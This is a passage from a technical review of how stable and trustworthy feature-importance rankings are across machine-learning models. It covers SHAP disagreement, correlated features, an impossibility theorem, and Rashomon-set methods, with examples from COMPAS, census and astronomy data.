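Accuracy does not seem to guarantee a stable ranking either. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, split benchmark datasets into training and test sets 100 times and checked whether each method's top features stayed the same. Within most datasets, the more accurate methods were no more stable than the less accurate ones. On one genetic dataset, permutation importance with a random forest had a stability score above 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings, while every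 other method scored below 0.3.

Methods of similar accuracy also ranked features differently. These comparisons mix types of score as well as types of model, so they don't isolate the effect of the model class. Still, Gan and colleagues found that permutation scores agreed best with the built-in scores of the model they were computed from, which suggests that the model matters a good deal. Their finding about accuracy is weaker evidence against the reply. The methods had similar accuracy on most datasets, so a relationship with accuracy would have been hard to detect. A ranking can also be steady without being right. For example, the linear class in the worked example would give X1 a score near zero in every large sample.

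### Models that make the same prediction

A stricter comparison would use only cases on which the models agree. Thackshanaramana did this in March 2026 with 24 datasets from medicine, finance, criminal justice and other fields, which ranged from 208 to 45,211 records and from 4 to 856 features. Four of the five models were built from trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest), and the fifth was logistic regression.

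Training each of the five models on each of the 24 datasets with three random seeds gave 360 fitted models. On average, all five made the same yes-or-no prediction for 68.3% of the test cases. For each of those cases, Thackshanaramana computed the rank correlation between the SHAP values of every pair of models, for a total of 93,510 comparisons. The correlation averaged 0.676 for two tree models and 0.415 for a tree model and logistic regression, a difference that was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets. Individual correlations varied widely, with 35.4% of all comparisons below 0.5 and 18.0% below 0.3.

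Models often disagreed even about the most important features. In an analysis of 20 of the datasets, 76.8% of pairs of models differed in at least one of their top three features, and 8.0% had none in common. When one model was a tree model and the other was logistic regression, 87.6% of pairs differed in at least one. If the mix of pairs was the same as in the full study, about 70% of pairs of tree models also differed, so analysts who use only tree models still face substantial disagreement.

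Thackshanaramana gives two cases in which the conflict could affect people. One uses Adult, a set of census records from which models predict whether a person has a high income. XGBoost and logistic regression agreed on the prediction for each of 200 people, but their top three features differed for 99.5% of them. XGBoost usually relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, and logistic regression on years of education, sex and age. Someone auditing the logistic regression for sex discrimination would therefore find a warning sign that the XGBoost explanation lacks.

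XGBoost may still have used information about sex, because a model can learn much of it from the categories "husband" and "wife" in the relationship column. The auditor would need to check what the leading features stand for, whichever model the institution used.

The other case concerns 7,214 defendants in the COMPAS data. For a defendant whom both models rated high-risk, XGBoost gave prior convictions 38% of the weight and age 24%, while logistic regression gave age 42% and prior convictions 29%. The main reason given to the defendant would therefore depend on the model. But both models ranked the same two features highest, so the conflict is milder than the change of main reason may suggest.

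The pattern is less clear for neural networks. In a further comparison of three model classes, Thackshanaramana found these averages:

| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| linear model and tree model | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| neural network and tree model | 0.509 | 48.8% |
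| linear model and neural network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The feature rankings from two neural networks agreed barely more than those from a neural network and a tree model. Networks with the same design can represent the same functions, so a limit of the class can't explain why their rankings differ. Thackshanaramana attributes the difference to training, which can lead two networks to different solutions with similar predictions, and acknowledges that the theory does not cover this effect.

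### How much of the gap comes from the model class

The study's title calls the models accurate, but their accuracy differed. Logistic regression classified 79.2% of test cases correctly on average, and the tree models between 81.8% and 82.7%. The rankings may therefore differ because logistic regression missed part of the pattern. Restricting the comparison to cases where the models agree only partly addresses this objection, because agreement here means the same yes-or-no prediction. If one model gives a defendant a 55% chance of reoffending and another gives 95%, both predict "yes", but their SHAP values divide up very different gaps between the prediction and the model's average prediction.

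Some of the difference between the tree models and logistic regression may also come from how importance was scored. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP, a fast, exact method for trees, on the tree models and KernelSHAP, which relies on sampling, on logistic regression. Repeated runs of KernelSHAP varied little, so random error is not the main concern. But the two methods can fill in hidden features differently, which matters when features are correlated.

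On five datasets, Thackshanaramana repeated the analysis with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a small linear model to the original model's behaviour near that case. The mean correlation was 0.658 between tree models and 0.580 between a tree model and logistic regression, a gap of 0.078, compared with 0.261 under SHAP. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME making every model look linear close up, which hides some of the differences between classes. That is plausible, but we would also expect a smaller gap if part of the SHAP gap came from using two procedures.

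The result Thackshanaramana considers central comes from a controlled experiment on 20 datasets. Two XGBoost models trained on identical data, differing only in random seed, had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000 on every dataset. XGBoost and logistic regression had a mean correlation of 0.369, and 61.9% of their comparisons fell below 0.5. Thackshanaramana concludes that the model class, not randomness in training, explains all of the disagreement.

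The study's use of default settings suggests a simpler reason for the perfect score. By default, XGBoost builds every tree from all the rows and columns, so there was no random sampling for the seed to control. The two models were therefore almost certainly identical. Lin and Wang's 100 XGBoost models, by contrast, ranked some features differently when only the seed changed, so the seed must have affected something in their set-up.

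A fairer baseline is the agreement between different tree algorithms trained on the same data. With this baseline, the gap is 0.261 in the main study and 0.192 in the comparison with neural networks, well below the 0.631 of the controlled experiment. The three boosting methods, which add trees one after another to correct earlier errors, had correlations of 0.71 to 0.73 with each other but only 0.59 to 0.61 with the random forest, which grows its trees separately. All four had correlations of about 0.40 to 0.43 with logistic regression, so the difference between trees and linear models is still larger than the differences among tree algorithms.

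Thackshanaramana also offers a theorem to show that the gap would survive unlimited data. It states that if the true function contains an interaction, tree models will agree with each other more than they agree with linear models, however large the dataset. The reasoning starts from the SHAP values of a linear model, which equal the feature's weight times its distance from the average:

φ(j) = w(j) × (x(j) − average of X(j))

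This formula includes no other feature, but in a tree the contribution of education can depend on experience. When it does, the two kinds of model will rank the features differently for some people.

That part of the argument is reasonable, but the theorem also states that the gap is zero if the true function has no interactions. The worked example, X1² + X2, is a counterexample. It has no interactions, because neither feature's effect depends on the other's value. For a case with x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, an unrestricted tree model gives X1 a SHAP value of 2² − 1 = 3 and X2 a value of 1. A linear model gives X1 a value of 0 and X2 a value of 1, so the order reverses. The order also reverses if X1² + X2 sets the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome, because symmetry again makes the linear weight of X1 zero.

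Thackshanaramana argues that trees and linear models become equivalent when the true process is additive, but this mistakenly treats additive functions as linear. A linear model also needs each feature's effect to be a straight line. To know whether the two rankings will agree, an analyst would therefore have to look for curved effects as well as interactions.

Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of models for each person and treating an explanation as unreliable when the average is below 0.5. When four models had an average above 0.7, a fifth model left out of the calculation agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana notes that the thresholds came from the same datasets as the test. The score also depends on which models the analyst includes. With four tree models and one linear model, six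 of the ten pairs compare trees with trees, so the score may still be fairly high when only the linear model misses a pattern.

### The freight study as a cleaner comparison

Balfaqih and Arief used the same version of KernelSHAP to score features in all six of their models. For logistic regression, they could also calculate the exact values, and the KernelSHAP estimates matched them almost perfectly. A difference in scoring method is therefore unlikely to explain the average overlap of 0.44 between two models' top-five lists.

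A deletion test also showed that the models used the features at the top of their own lists. When Balfaqih and Arief replaced a model's five leading features with their average values, the predicted probability of air transport changed by 18.3 percentage points on average. Replacing five random features changed it by 4.7 points. Averages are odd values for a yes-or-no feature such as "destination: Nigeria", so the researchers repeated the test with values drawn from real shipments and got a similar result.

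The three neural networks show the effect of a model's limits most directly. The two small networks, one with a single layer of two neurons and the other with a single layer of eight, gave the destination high importance, as logistic regression did. The largest, with three layers of 64 neurons each, produced a ranking more like those of the tree models. A model's capacity to represent complicated patterns therefore seems to affect the ranking more than whether it is a network or a tree.

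Accuracy rose along with this change. The random forest classified 86.8% of shipments correctly, the boosted trees 86.7% and the largest network 85.0%, compared with 83.3% to 84.4% for the other three models. This fits the reply that analysts should use the better model's ranking, and it gives them some reason to prefer the list headed by quantity and weight. The advantage is small, though, and gives little help in ordering those features among themselves.

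Besides limits on the model class, retraining changed the rankings in this study. When Balfaqih and Arief retrained the models on new random splits, the average overlap between top-five lists was 0.80 for the boosted trees, 0.76 for the random forest and 0.38 for one of the small networks. That network's rankings differed between retrainings about as much as rankings differed between models, although averaging over retrainings had removed much of the noise from the comparison between models.

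The result also depends on how agreement is measured. Rank correlations between models over all 47 features were high, from 0.83 to 0.98, because most of the features are indicators for individual countries and every model gives most of those little importance. The rankings differ mainly in the few features that a logistics manager would want to know about. These differences can also disappear for a single shipment. For one delivery of test kits by air, all six models gave the Nigeria indicator the largest positive contribution.

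Balfaqih and Arief recommend that a logistics team act on the features that lead in every candidate model, such as quantity and the Nigeria indicator, and treat a feature that leads in only one as a hypothesis to check. This protects the team from acting on a pattern that one algorithm found by chance. But it also leads the team to set aside a feature whose effect the most restricted model cannot represent. In the worked example, a team that compared the unrestricted model with the linear one would act on X2 and set X1 aside, although X1 accounts for two-thirds of the variation in the outcome. Before applying the rule, the team should check whether the model that ranks a feature low could have represented its effect, for example by plotting the outcome against the feature or by adding a squared term to the linear model.

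## How equally accurate models divide credit between correlated features

Rankings can also differ between models that all represent the true relationship. Suppose again that two features are exact copies of each other, and that the outcome is their sum plus noise. A linear model b1·x1 + b2·x2 predicts equally well with any weights that add up to 2, such as 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 5 and −3, so no amount of data can show which feature matters more. The total of 2 is a fact about the population, but the learning algorithm determines how it is divided between the two features. Thesis X holds that feature importance in general is a by-product of the learning algorithm.

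### Near-duplicates and the amount of data

Real features are rarely exact copies. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the noise also has variance 1. If ρ is below 1, weights of 1 and 1 are the only optimum. A model with weights of 2 and 0 has an extra squared error of 2(1 − ρ), which is tiny when the correlation is high. In ordinary regression on n cases, the estimated difference between the two weights has a standard error of √(2 / (n(1 − ρ))). The table shows how quickly this uncertainty grows with the correlation.

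| Correlation | Extra error from weights of 2 and 0 | Cases needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 20,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 200,000 |

Lin and Wang's XGBoost rankings changed with the random seed on a dataset of 30,000 credit-card accounts. In this linear example, that many cases would be enough to determine how credit is divided between the correlated features at a correlation of 0.99, but not at 0.999. An unstable ranking may therefore simply result from too little data.

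*Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) points out that highly correlated features are not always interchangeable. Income and spending are correlated across households, but savings are the difference between them. If the two have equal variances and a correlation of 0.99, either one alone explains 0.5% of the variance in savings, while both together explain all of it. A model of savings therefore cannot shift weight from one to the other without losing accuracy.

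### Ridge regression and the lasso

Ridge regression and the lasso are linear models that add a penalty for large weights. Ridge penalises the sum of the squared weights. If two features are exact copies, weights of 1 and 1 give a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2, while 2 and 0 give 4, so ridge divides the weight equally. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2 in both cases, so the split depends on the software. A program that starts from zero and updates one weight at a time gives all the weight to the feature it updates first.

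With near-duplicate features, lasso and ridge both start from whatever imbalance the sample happens to contain. At a correlation of 0.999 with 1,000 cases, the difference between the unpenalised weights has a standard error of 1.4, so neither of the two samples below would be unusual. Both methods use a penalty strength, λ, of 0.19. Each minimises half the mean squared error plus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute weights for the lasso and half of λ times the sum of the squared weights for ridge.

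| Method | Weights in one sample | Weights in another sample |
|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 1.70 and 0.30 | 2.10 and −0.10 |
| ridge | 0.917 and 0.910 | 0.919 and 0.907 |
| lasso | 1.60 and 0.20 | 1.81 and 0 |

Ridge multiplies the sum of the weights by (1 + ρ)/(1 + ρ + λ) and their difference by (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + λ). Here it reduces the sum by 9% and the difference by more than 99%. The lasso subtracts the same amount, λ/(1 + ρ), from both weights, so their difference doesn't change until the smaller weight reaches zero.

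*Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) cites earlier work showing that the lasso tends to keep one feature at random from a correlated set and discard most of the others. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), by the independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, makes the stronger claim that the lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group at any correlation above zero, which would make the ratio of that feature's score to a discarded feature's score infinite.

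With unlimited data and a correlation ρ below 1, the lasso gives the two features in this example equal weights. The quantity it minimises has a single lowest point, and swapping the features leaves the problem unchanged, so the weights at that point must be equal. If the penalty λ is less than 1 + ρ, each weight is 1 − λ/(1 + ρ). For example, with a correlation of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.19, both weights are 0.9.

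The lasso drops one feature only if sampling noise pushes the smaller weight below λ/(1 + ρ). With 1,000 cases and the same penalty, this almost never happens at a correlation of 0.9 or 0.99, but it happens in about 20% of samples at 0.999 and 69% at 0.9999. A much heavier penalty can also leave only one feature, because one weight reaches zero slightly before the other, but only over a range of penalties as wide as the difference between the unpenalised weights. All-or-nothing selection therefore requires near-duplicate features or noisy data, so the older wording, "tends to", is the accurate one.

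### Boosting and the feature that comes first

In gradient boosting, which XGBoost uses, each new tree fits the residuals, the errors left by the earlier trees. When features A and B are near-duplicates, the first split uses whichever predicts slightly better in the sample.

In a companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that this start reinforces itself. A first split on A removes some of the signal that A and B share, which makes both less useful to later trees. But A keeps a small edge, they say, which accumulates over thousands of trees and produces what they call first-mover bias.

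Fitting residuals does not by itself favour the feature chosen first, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the outcome is A + B and each boosting step fits a straight line to one feature. After a full step on A, the residuals have no correlation with A, but their covariance with B is 1 − ρ², or 0.19 when the correlation ρ between A and B is 0.9. The next step therefore uses B. The same is true of smaller steps, because a step on A reduces the residuals' covariance with A more than their covariance with B. Trees fit cruder shapes than straight lines, so XGBoost may behave differently.

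Caraker and colleagues simulated a group of five equally influential features with a correlation of 0.9. The leading feature's share of the group's importance rose steadily as one model gained trees, but stayed flat when they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models.

The other main evidence is less clear. A single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible rankings. At a feature correlation of 0.9, the mean rank correlation between its runs was 0.938, compared with 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model. But the large model's rankings were also less reproducible when the features were uncorrelated (0.955 against 0.972), so correlation cannot be the whole explanation. The large model also predicted worse, with a typical error of 0.733 against 0.613, which suggests overfitting.

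A further experiment crossed seven random datasets with seven training seeds to separate the effects of data and training on the importance scores of the tuned models. Training accounted for 41% of the variance in the scores and the choice of dataset for 38%. Repeating only the data collection would thus miss about as much of the uncertainty as repeating only the training.

*The Attribution Impossibility* also gives a formula for the size of the imbalance. Once a tree has split on A, only a share 1 − ρ² of B's variance is independent of A. Caraker and colleagues assume that A and B then receive splits in the ratio 1 to 1 − ρ², and that importance is proportional to the number of splits. The first feature's score should therefore exceed the other's by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), which grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. They compared this prediction with split counts from XGBoost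 models of 100 trees, trained on simulated data with two groups of five correlated features:

| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| predicted ratio | 1.10 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| one split per tree (stumps) | 1.28 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The formula's estimates are far too high for strong correlations and too low for weak ones. The overestimate probably occurs because the formula assumes that A's full signal is available in every round, although earlier trees have already used part of it. The derivation also assumes a small learning rate, where each tree makes only a small correction, but these models used a rate of 1.

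To improve the fit, Caraker and colleagues change the formula to 1/(1 − αρ²), where α is the share of a feature's signal that one tree captures. A single split captures at most 2/π, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. With that value, the formula gives 2.07 for stumps at a correlation of 0.9, close to the measured 1.99. But with this α the corrected ratio can't exceed 2.75, even for exact copies, whereas the original ratio grows without limit. Trees of depth 3 need an α of 0.30, and no value fits trees of depth 10.

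### Random forests and the number of candidates per split

A random forest trains each tree on a random resample of the data and usually considers only a random subset of the features at each split. A feature may never be chosen for a split, and can therefore look irrelevant, if a slightly better near-duplicate is always available. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) calls this masking and notes that random subsets reduce it but may not eliminate it, depending on their size.

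The effect of the subset's size is easy to calculate for one split. Suppose there are ten features, and A beats its near-duplicate B whenever both are candidates. B can then win only when the subset includes B and leaves out A. With m candidates, B's share of the splits that go to either feature is (10 − m)/(19 − m):

| Candidates per split | Share to A | Share to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
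| 3 | 56% | 44% |
| 5 | 64% | 36% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

If A's advantage is so small that it disappears in many resamples, B will win some splits even when every feature is a candidate. A forest that considers all features at each split therefore concentrates importance on one feature only if that feature is reliably better.

*Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance* (2020) finds that when two correlated features play symmetric roles in a linear outcome, a feature's importance can still vary drastically from one tree to another. It recommends averaging over many shallow trees, with the candidate features for each split chosen at random.

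The number of candidate features tried at each split affects the size of the importance scores as well as their division between correlated features. In a simulation with 200 features in *Random Forests* (2008), raising this number from the default of 14 to 100 more than doubled the scores. Adding correlated copies of an influential feature steadily lowered the scores of its group, but with 20 copies the highest score in the group was still about a third of the feature's original score. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* recommends trying several numbers of candidates when features are correlated, even if the default predicts best.

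### Galaxies whose forests concentrated importance

Forests concentrated importance and boosting spread it in an April 2026 study of simulated galaxies. In *Understanding the regulation of star formation within TNG100 galaxies on kpc-scales*, McDonough, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) divided 6,189 galaxies into about 63,000 rings. They trained forests and XGBoost models to predict whether each ring was still forming stars or had largely stopped, which astronomers call quenching. The six features included the masses of the central black hole, the galaxy's stars and the halo (the larger structure to which the galaxy belongs). These masses are strongly correlated.

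For central galaxies, the most massive in their halos, the forest gave black hole mass 75% of the importance and XGBoost gave it 51%. For small satellite galaxies, the forest gave halo mass 92% and XGBoost gave it 63%. XGBoost assigned most of the difference to black hole mass, which received 34%, compared with 5% in the forest. The models had similar accuracy, and both algorithms ranked the same feature first in every category of galaxy.

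The forest's settings explain much of this. McDonough and colleagues let it consider every feature at each split because they wanted it to choose the strongest predictor whenever that predictor was present. They suggest that XGBoost spreads importance because later trees correct the errors that remain after the leading feature has been used. This explanation agrees with the straight-line calculation above, not with the first-mover account.

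However, differences in scoring and tree depth complicate the comparison. The forest scores measure the reduction in impurity, while the XGBoost scores count splits, so a minor split counts as much as a major one. McDonough and colleagues report that using a score based on the gain from each split instead made no significant difference. The XGBoost trees were also limited to three levels, while the forest's trees could grow much deeper.

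When McDonough and colleagues predicted the rate of star formation in large satellites, the forest gave 99% of the importance to the local density of stars. XGBoost gave that feature 61% and black hole mass 33%, and it explained more of the variance in new galaxies (32% against 25%). The forest may have missed useful information in black hole mass, which is a reason for caution about their view that the forest is more reliable for finding the main drivers.

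De Unánue and Sobrino exempt astronomical classification from their claims, but the division of credit depends on the algorithm here too. Results from both algorithms support the claim that black hole mass is the best single predictor of quenching in central galaxies, so an astronomer could defend it, but the 75% figure comes from one algorithm with one setting.

### The theorem of faithful, stable and complete rankings

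In May 2026, Caraker and colleagues turned this kind of disagreement into an impossibility theorem. It concerns three properties that an analyst might want from a reported ranking:

- A faithful ranking puts A above B whenever the model gives A the higher score.
- A stable ranking stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

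The theorem assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, some model in the class scores A above B and another scores B above A. It concludes that no ranking can have all three properties. The proof takes four steps:

1. By assumption, there is a model f that scores A above B and a model g that scores B above A.
2. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first. Suppose it is A.
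3. A stable ranking then puts A first for g as well.
4. A faithful ranking must put B first for g, which is a contradiction.

The researchers verified the theorem in Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, along with 304 other theorems and lemmas. The core result needs no axioms beyond the assumption about opposite rankings. The work also exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of their axioms. Lean confirms only that conclusions follow from premises. It verified the boosting ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²), for example, even though that ratio depends on axioms about split counts that the measurements contradict.

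The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption, because if two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no single fixed list can match both. It is harder to establish when such models exist, which Caraker and colleagues do with an argument from symmetry. If a model relies more on A than on B, exchanging the roles of the two features produces a model that relies more on B. When A and B are interchangeable in the population, the new model is exactly as accurate as the old one.

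This argument shows that both models exist, but a learning algorithm need not produce both. Fifty XGBoost models trained with different seeds, but without random sampling of rows or columns, gave identical rankings, which supports the earlier explanation of the perfect correlation in Thackshanaramana's experiment. New data or settings could still change such a ranking. With unlimited data, ordinary regression on near-duplicates always gives weights of 1 and 1, which contradicts Caraker and colleagues' claim that the ranking of symmetric features is a coin flip even with infinite data. Models with unequal weights are nearly as good, but regression does not produce them.

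The theorem also treats large and small differences in scores alike. In the example above, ridge weights of 0.917 and 0.910 would swap places in about half of all samples, and so would lasso weights of 1.60 and 0.20. Both count as failures of stability, but the ridge scores at least show that the features are practically equal. Reporting a tie avoids the contradiction by giving up completeness, and averaging scores over many retrained models is one way to approach a tie.

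### Correlated features with unequal roles

The symmetry argument does not apply when one feature has a clearly larger effect. Caraker and colleagues express this with a flip rate, the share of retrained models that reverse a pair's usual order. If the gap between two features' scores averages Δ across models, with a standard deviation of σ, and is roughly normally distributed, then

flip rate = Φ(−Δ/σ)

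where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The rate is 50% when the average gap is zero, 16% when it is one standard deviation and 2% when it is two. In 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, the formula matched the measured rates well for gaps above half a standard deviation. For smaller gaps it predicted an average rate of 40%, while the actual rate was 18%.

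A correlation coefficient is not enough to show that the ranking of two features is arbitrary. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, borrowers' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions. None of the correlated pairs in that dataset had an unstable ranking. In a set of breast cancer measurements, by contrast, the perimeter and area of cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and almost equal importance, and their flip rate was 48%.

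It is less clear how unequal the effects must be for the ranking to be stable. Caraker and colleagues simulated two features with a correlation of 0.9 and varied the difference between their true weights. In one set of results, a difference of 0.2 still gave a flip rate of 48%, and the flips disappeared only at a difference of 1. In a finer set at the same correlation, weights of 1.1 and 0.9, also a difference of 0.2, were enough to eliminate them. In both sets, a large enough difference made the ranking stable, but the results do not give a threshold that an analyst could use.

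### How often retraining reverses a pair

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each one, changing only the random seed, and examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction. They called a dataset unstable if more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) reversed at least one such pair. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable.

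A dataset counted as unstable if any two features reversed order in the ranking, even two that hardly mattered. The paper's introduction describes this as a change in the "most important feature", which the survey did not measure. Datasets with more features have many more pairs that could reverse. Of the 43 datasets with 20 or more features, 40 were unstable, compared with only 12 of the 34 with fewer.

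Caraker and colleagues call 68% conservative, because testing 20 models would miss about two-thirds of the pairs whose true flip rate is exactly 10%. But they also calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they varied independently, the chance that at least one would cross is about 90%. The survey is good evidence that retraining often reorders some correlated features, but it doesn't show how often a reader would draw a different conclusion about the top-ranked ones.

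In the breast cancer data, 162 of the 435 feature pairs had flip rates above 10% when both the seed and the division into training and test data varied, and 102 did when only the seed varied. With 20 neural networks in place of XGBoost, the number was 380. Repeated runs of KernelSHAP on a single network produced only 47 such pairs, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks. This supports Thackshanaramana's suggestion that training can lead similar networks to different solutions.

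The number of unstable datasets also depends on how the analyst configures the algorithm. Caraker and colleagues repeated the survey on eight of the datasets with three settings. Five were unstable with the original trees, four with deeper trees and six with shallow trees that learned quickly.

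## Ranges of importance over all good models

If retraining can reverse the order of two features without changing accuracy, a ranking from one model shows only one of the orders that the data allow. One response is to report a feature's importance in every good model. The idea goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 used the name "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many models can fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give different accounts of one encounter. Breiman suggested combining the models into one, but Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) point out in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* that there may also be many equally good combinations.

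### Model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues start with a reference model, such as the most accurate one available, and a tolerance, ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected error is at most ε above that of the reference model:

R(ε) = { f in the class : error(f) ≤ error(reference) + ε }

Each model in the set has its own permutation importance for a given feature. The lowest and highest of these values form the feature's model class reliance:

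model class reliance = [ lowest importance in R(ε), highest importance in R(ε) ]

If the highest value is small, no good model makes much use of the feature, and the analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest value is large, every good model depends on it.

The range depends on the population, the loss, the model class and the tolerance, but not on the learning algorithm that picks one model from the class. An analyst who uses ridge regression and one who uses the lasso may get models that rank two correlated features differently, but they would get the same range if they agreed to consider all linear functions whose loss is within 5% of the lowest. The first premise of the argument from Thesis X, that rankings change with the algorithm, therefore does not apply to these ranges.

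### The range for two correlated features

Take again two features that each have variance 1 and a correlation of ρ, and an outcome that is their sum plus noise with variance 1. For a linear model with weights b1 and b2, a formula from Fisher and colleagues gives

permutation importance of X1 = 2·b1·(1 + ρ − ρ·b2)

The best model has weights of 1 and 1 and an error of 1. Any other linear model has an extra error of

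(b1 − 1)² + (b2 − 1)² + 2ρ·(b1 − 1)(b2 − 1)

Let the correlation be 0.9 and the tolerance 0.05, or 5% of the best model's error. In the best model, the importance of X1 is 2 × (1.9 − 0.9) = 2. A model with weights of 1.5 on X1 and 0.5 on X2 has an extra error of 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.05, so it is just inside the Rashomon set. In that model, the importance of X1 is 3 × (1.9 − 0.45) = 4.35. With the weights swapped, it is 1 × (1.9 − 1.35) = 0.55. These are the two extremes, to two decimal places, so the model class reliance of X1 is [0.55, 4.35]. The range for X2 is the same, by symmetry.

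| Correlation | Range with a 1% tolerance | Range with a 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 to 2.20 | 1.55 to 2.45 |
| 0.9 | 1.24 to 2.94 | 0.55 to 4.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 to 5.80 | about 0 to 13.24 |

With a correlation of 0.99 and a 5% tolerance, a good model can ignore X1 completely. The upper limit of 13.24 comes from a model with weights of 2.58 and −0.58. In real cases the second term cancels part of the first, but shuffling X1 disrupts this cancellation and produces large errors, much as in the earlier example of a model that predicts x − z.

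### Race and sex in the Broward County records

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS risk scores. The COMPAS formula is secret, but the news organisation ProPublica had published the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Using the records of 3,373 Black and white defendants, the researchers asked how much a model could rely on race and sex while still predicting the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. The models predicted this score, not whether the person reoffended.

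They used 500 records to choose a flexible class of curved functions, fit a reference model and set the tolerance at 10% of its cross-validated error. They then measured importance on the other 2,873 records, shuffling the variables in two groups. One group was race and sex, and the other was age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony. Their scores are ratios, so 1 means shuffling leaves the error unchanged and 2 means it doubles the error.

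| Features shuffled | Reference model | Range over good models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Shuffling race and sex raised a good model's error by at most 56%, while shuffling age and criminal history raised it by at least 77%. The two ranges do not overlap, although their 95% intervals overlap slightly. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play no role to a modest role in the score, and a smaller role than age and criminal history.

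To apply the result to COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues have to assume that some good model in their class relies on race and sex, or on unmeasured stand-ins for them, as much as COMPAS does. Nobody outside the company can check this. A low score for race also doesn't rule out an indirect influence. They note that prior convictions can partly stand in for race where the police arrest some groups more often than others, and prior offences were grouped separately from race and sex.

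### Importance clouds and consensus orders

Separate ranges do not show how the importance of one feature varies with that of another. In the worked example with a correlation of 0.9, both features have a range of 0.55 to 4.35, but no good model scores low on both. When X1 scores 0.55, X2 scores about 4.35, and across all the good models the two scores add up to between 3.9 and 4.9.

*Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2019) keeps this information by treating each model's scores as the coordinates of a point. The cloud is the set of points for all the good models, and an analyst can plot it for two features at a time. A downward slope means the features can replace each other, while an upward slope means models tend to use both or neither. For linear models with uncorrelated features, the cloud is an ellipse (or its equivalent in more dimensions) with axes parallel to those of the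 plot.

Dong and Rudin illustrate the benefit with an imaginary population in which past offending leads to reoffending, regardless of race or age, but the courts are more likely to convict people who are young or Black. Race, age and criminal record therefore all carry information about past offending, and a good model may rely mainly on any one of them. An analyst who found only the model based on race might conclude that reoffending depends on race. With the cloud, the analyst would see that race matters only in models that make little use of age and criminal record. Dong and Rudin also suggest using the cloud to choose a model, for instance one that predicts almost as well as the best but relies less on race or self-reported income.

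A cloud with dozens of features is hard to read. An alternative, proposed in *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021), is to rank one feature above another only if every good model does. Other pairs stay unranked, so the result is a partial order, which avoids the conflict in the impossibility theorem by giving up completeness. It can also include comparisons that separate ranges would miss, because two features' ranges can overlap even when one of them scores higher in every good model.

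Laberge and colleagues demonstrate the problem with five neural networks trained on simulated data. The outcome depends on X1 and X2 in exactly the same way, less on X3 and not at all on X4. The networks' typical errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, while the outcome's standard deviation was 4.91. For one test case in which all four features had the same value, four networks gave X2 a larger SHAP value than X1, and averaging all five would also have put X2 first. But the network that disagreed had the second-lowest error. The partial order leaves X1 and X2 unranked relative to each other, which matches the true function, and places both above X3 and X3 above X4.

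Laberge and colleagues developed the method for additive models, kernel regression and random forests. It works with local attributions such as SHAP values, not with permutation importance. The method is cautious because it requires all models within the tolerance to agree on a comparison. One unusual model is enough to remove a comparison, so a larger tolerance can only reduce the number that remain.

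### Ranges that change with the sample

An analyst has to estimate the Rashomon set from a sample, and the estimate can be very unstable. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues drew 500 bootstrap samples from an artificial dataset of 124 cases, making each one by drawing 124 cases at random with replacement. They found all the good decision trees for each sample, and the number of trees varied from ten to more than ten thousand. The importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample, so some good trees did not need it, but from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, where every good tree needed it.

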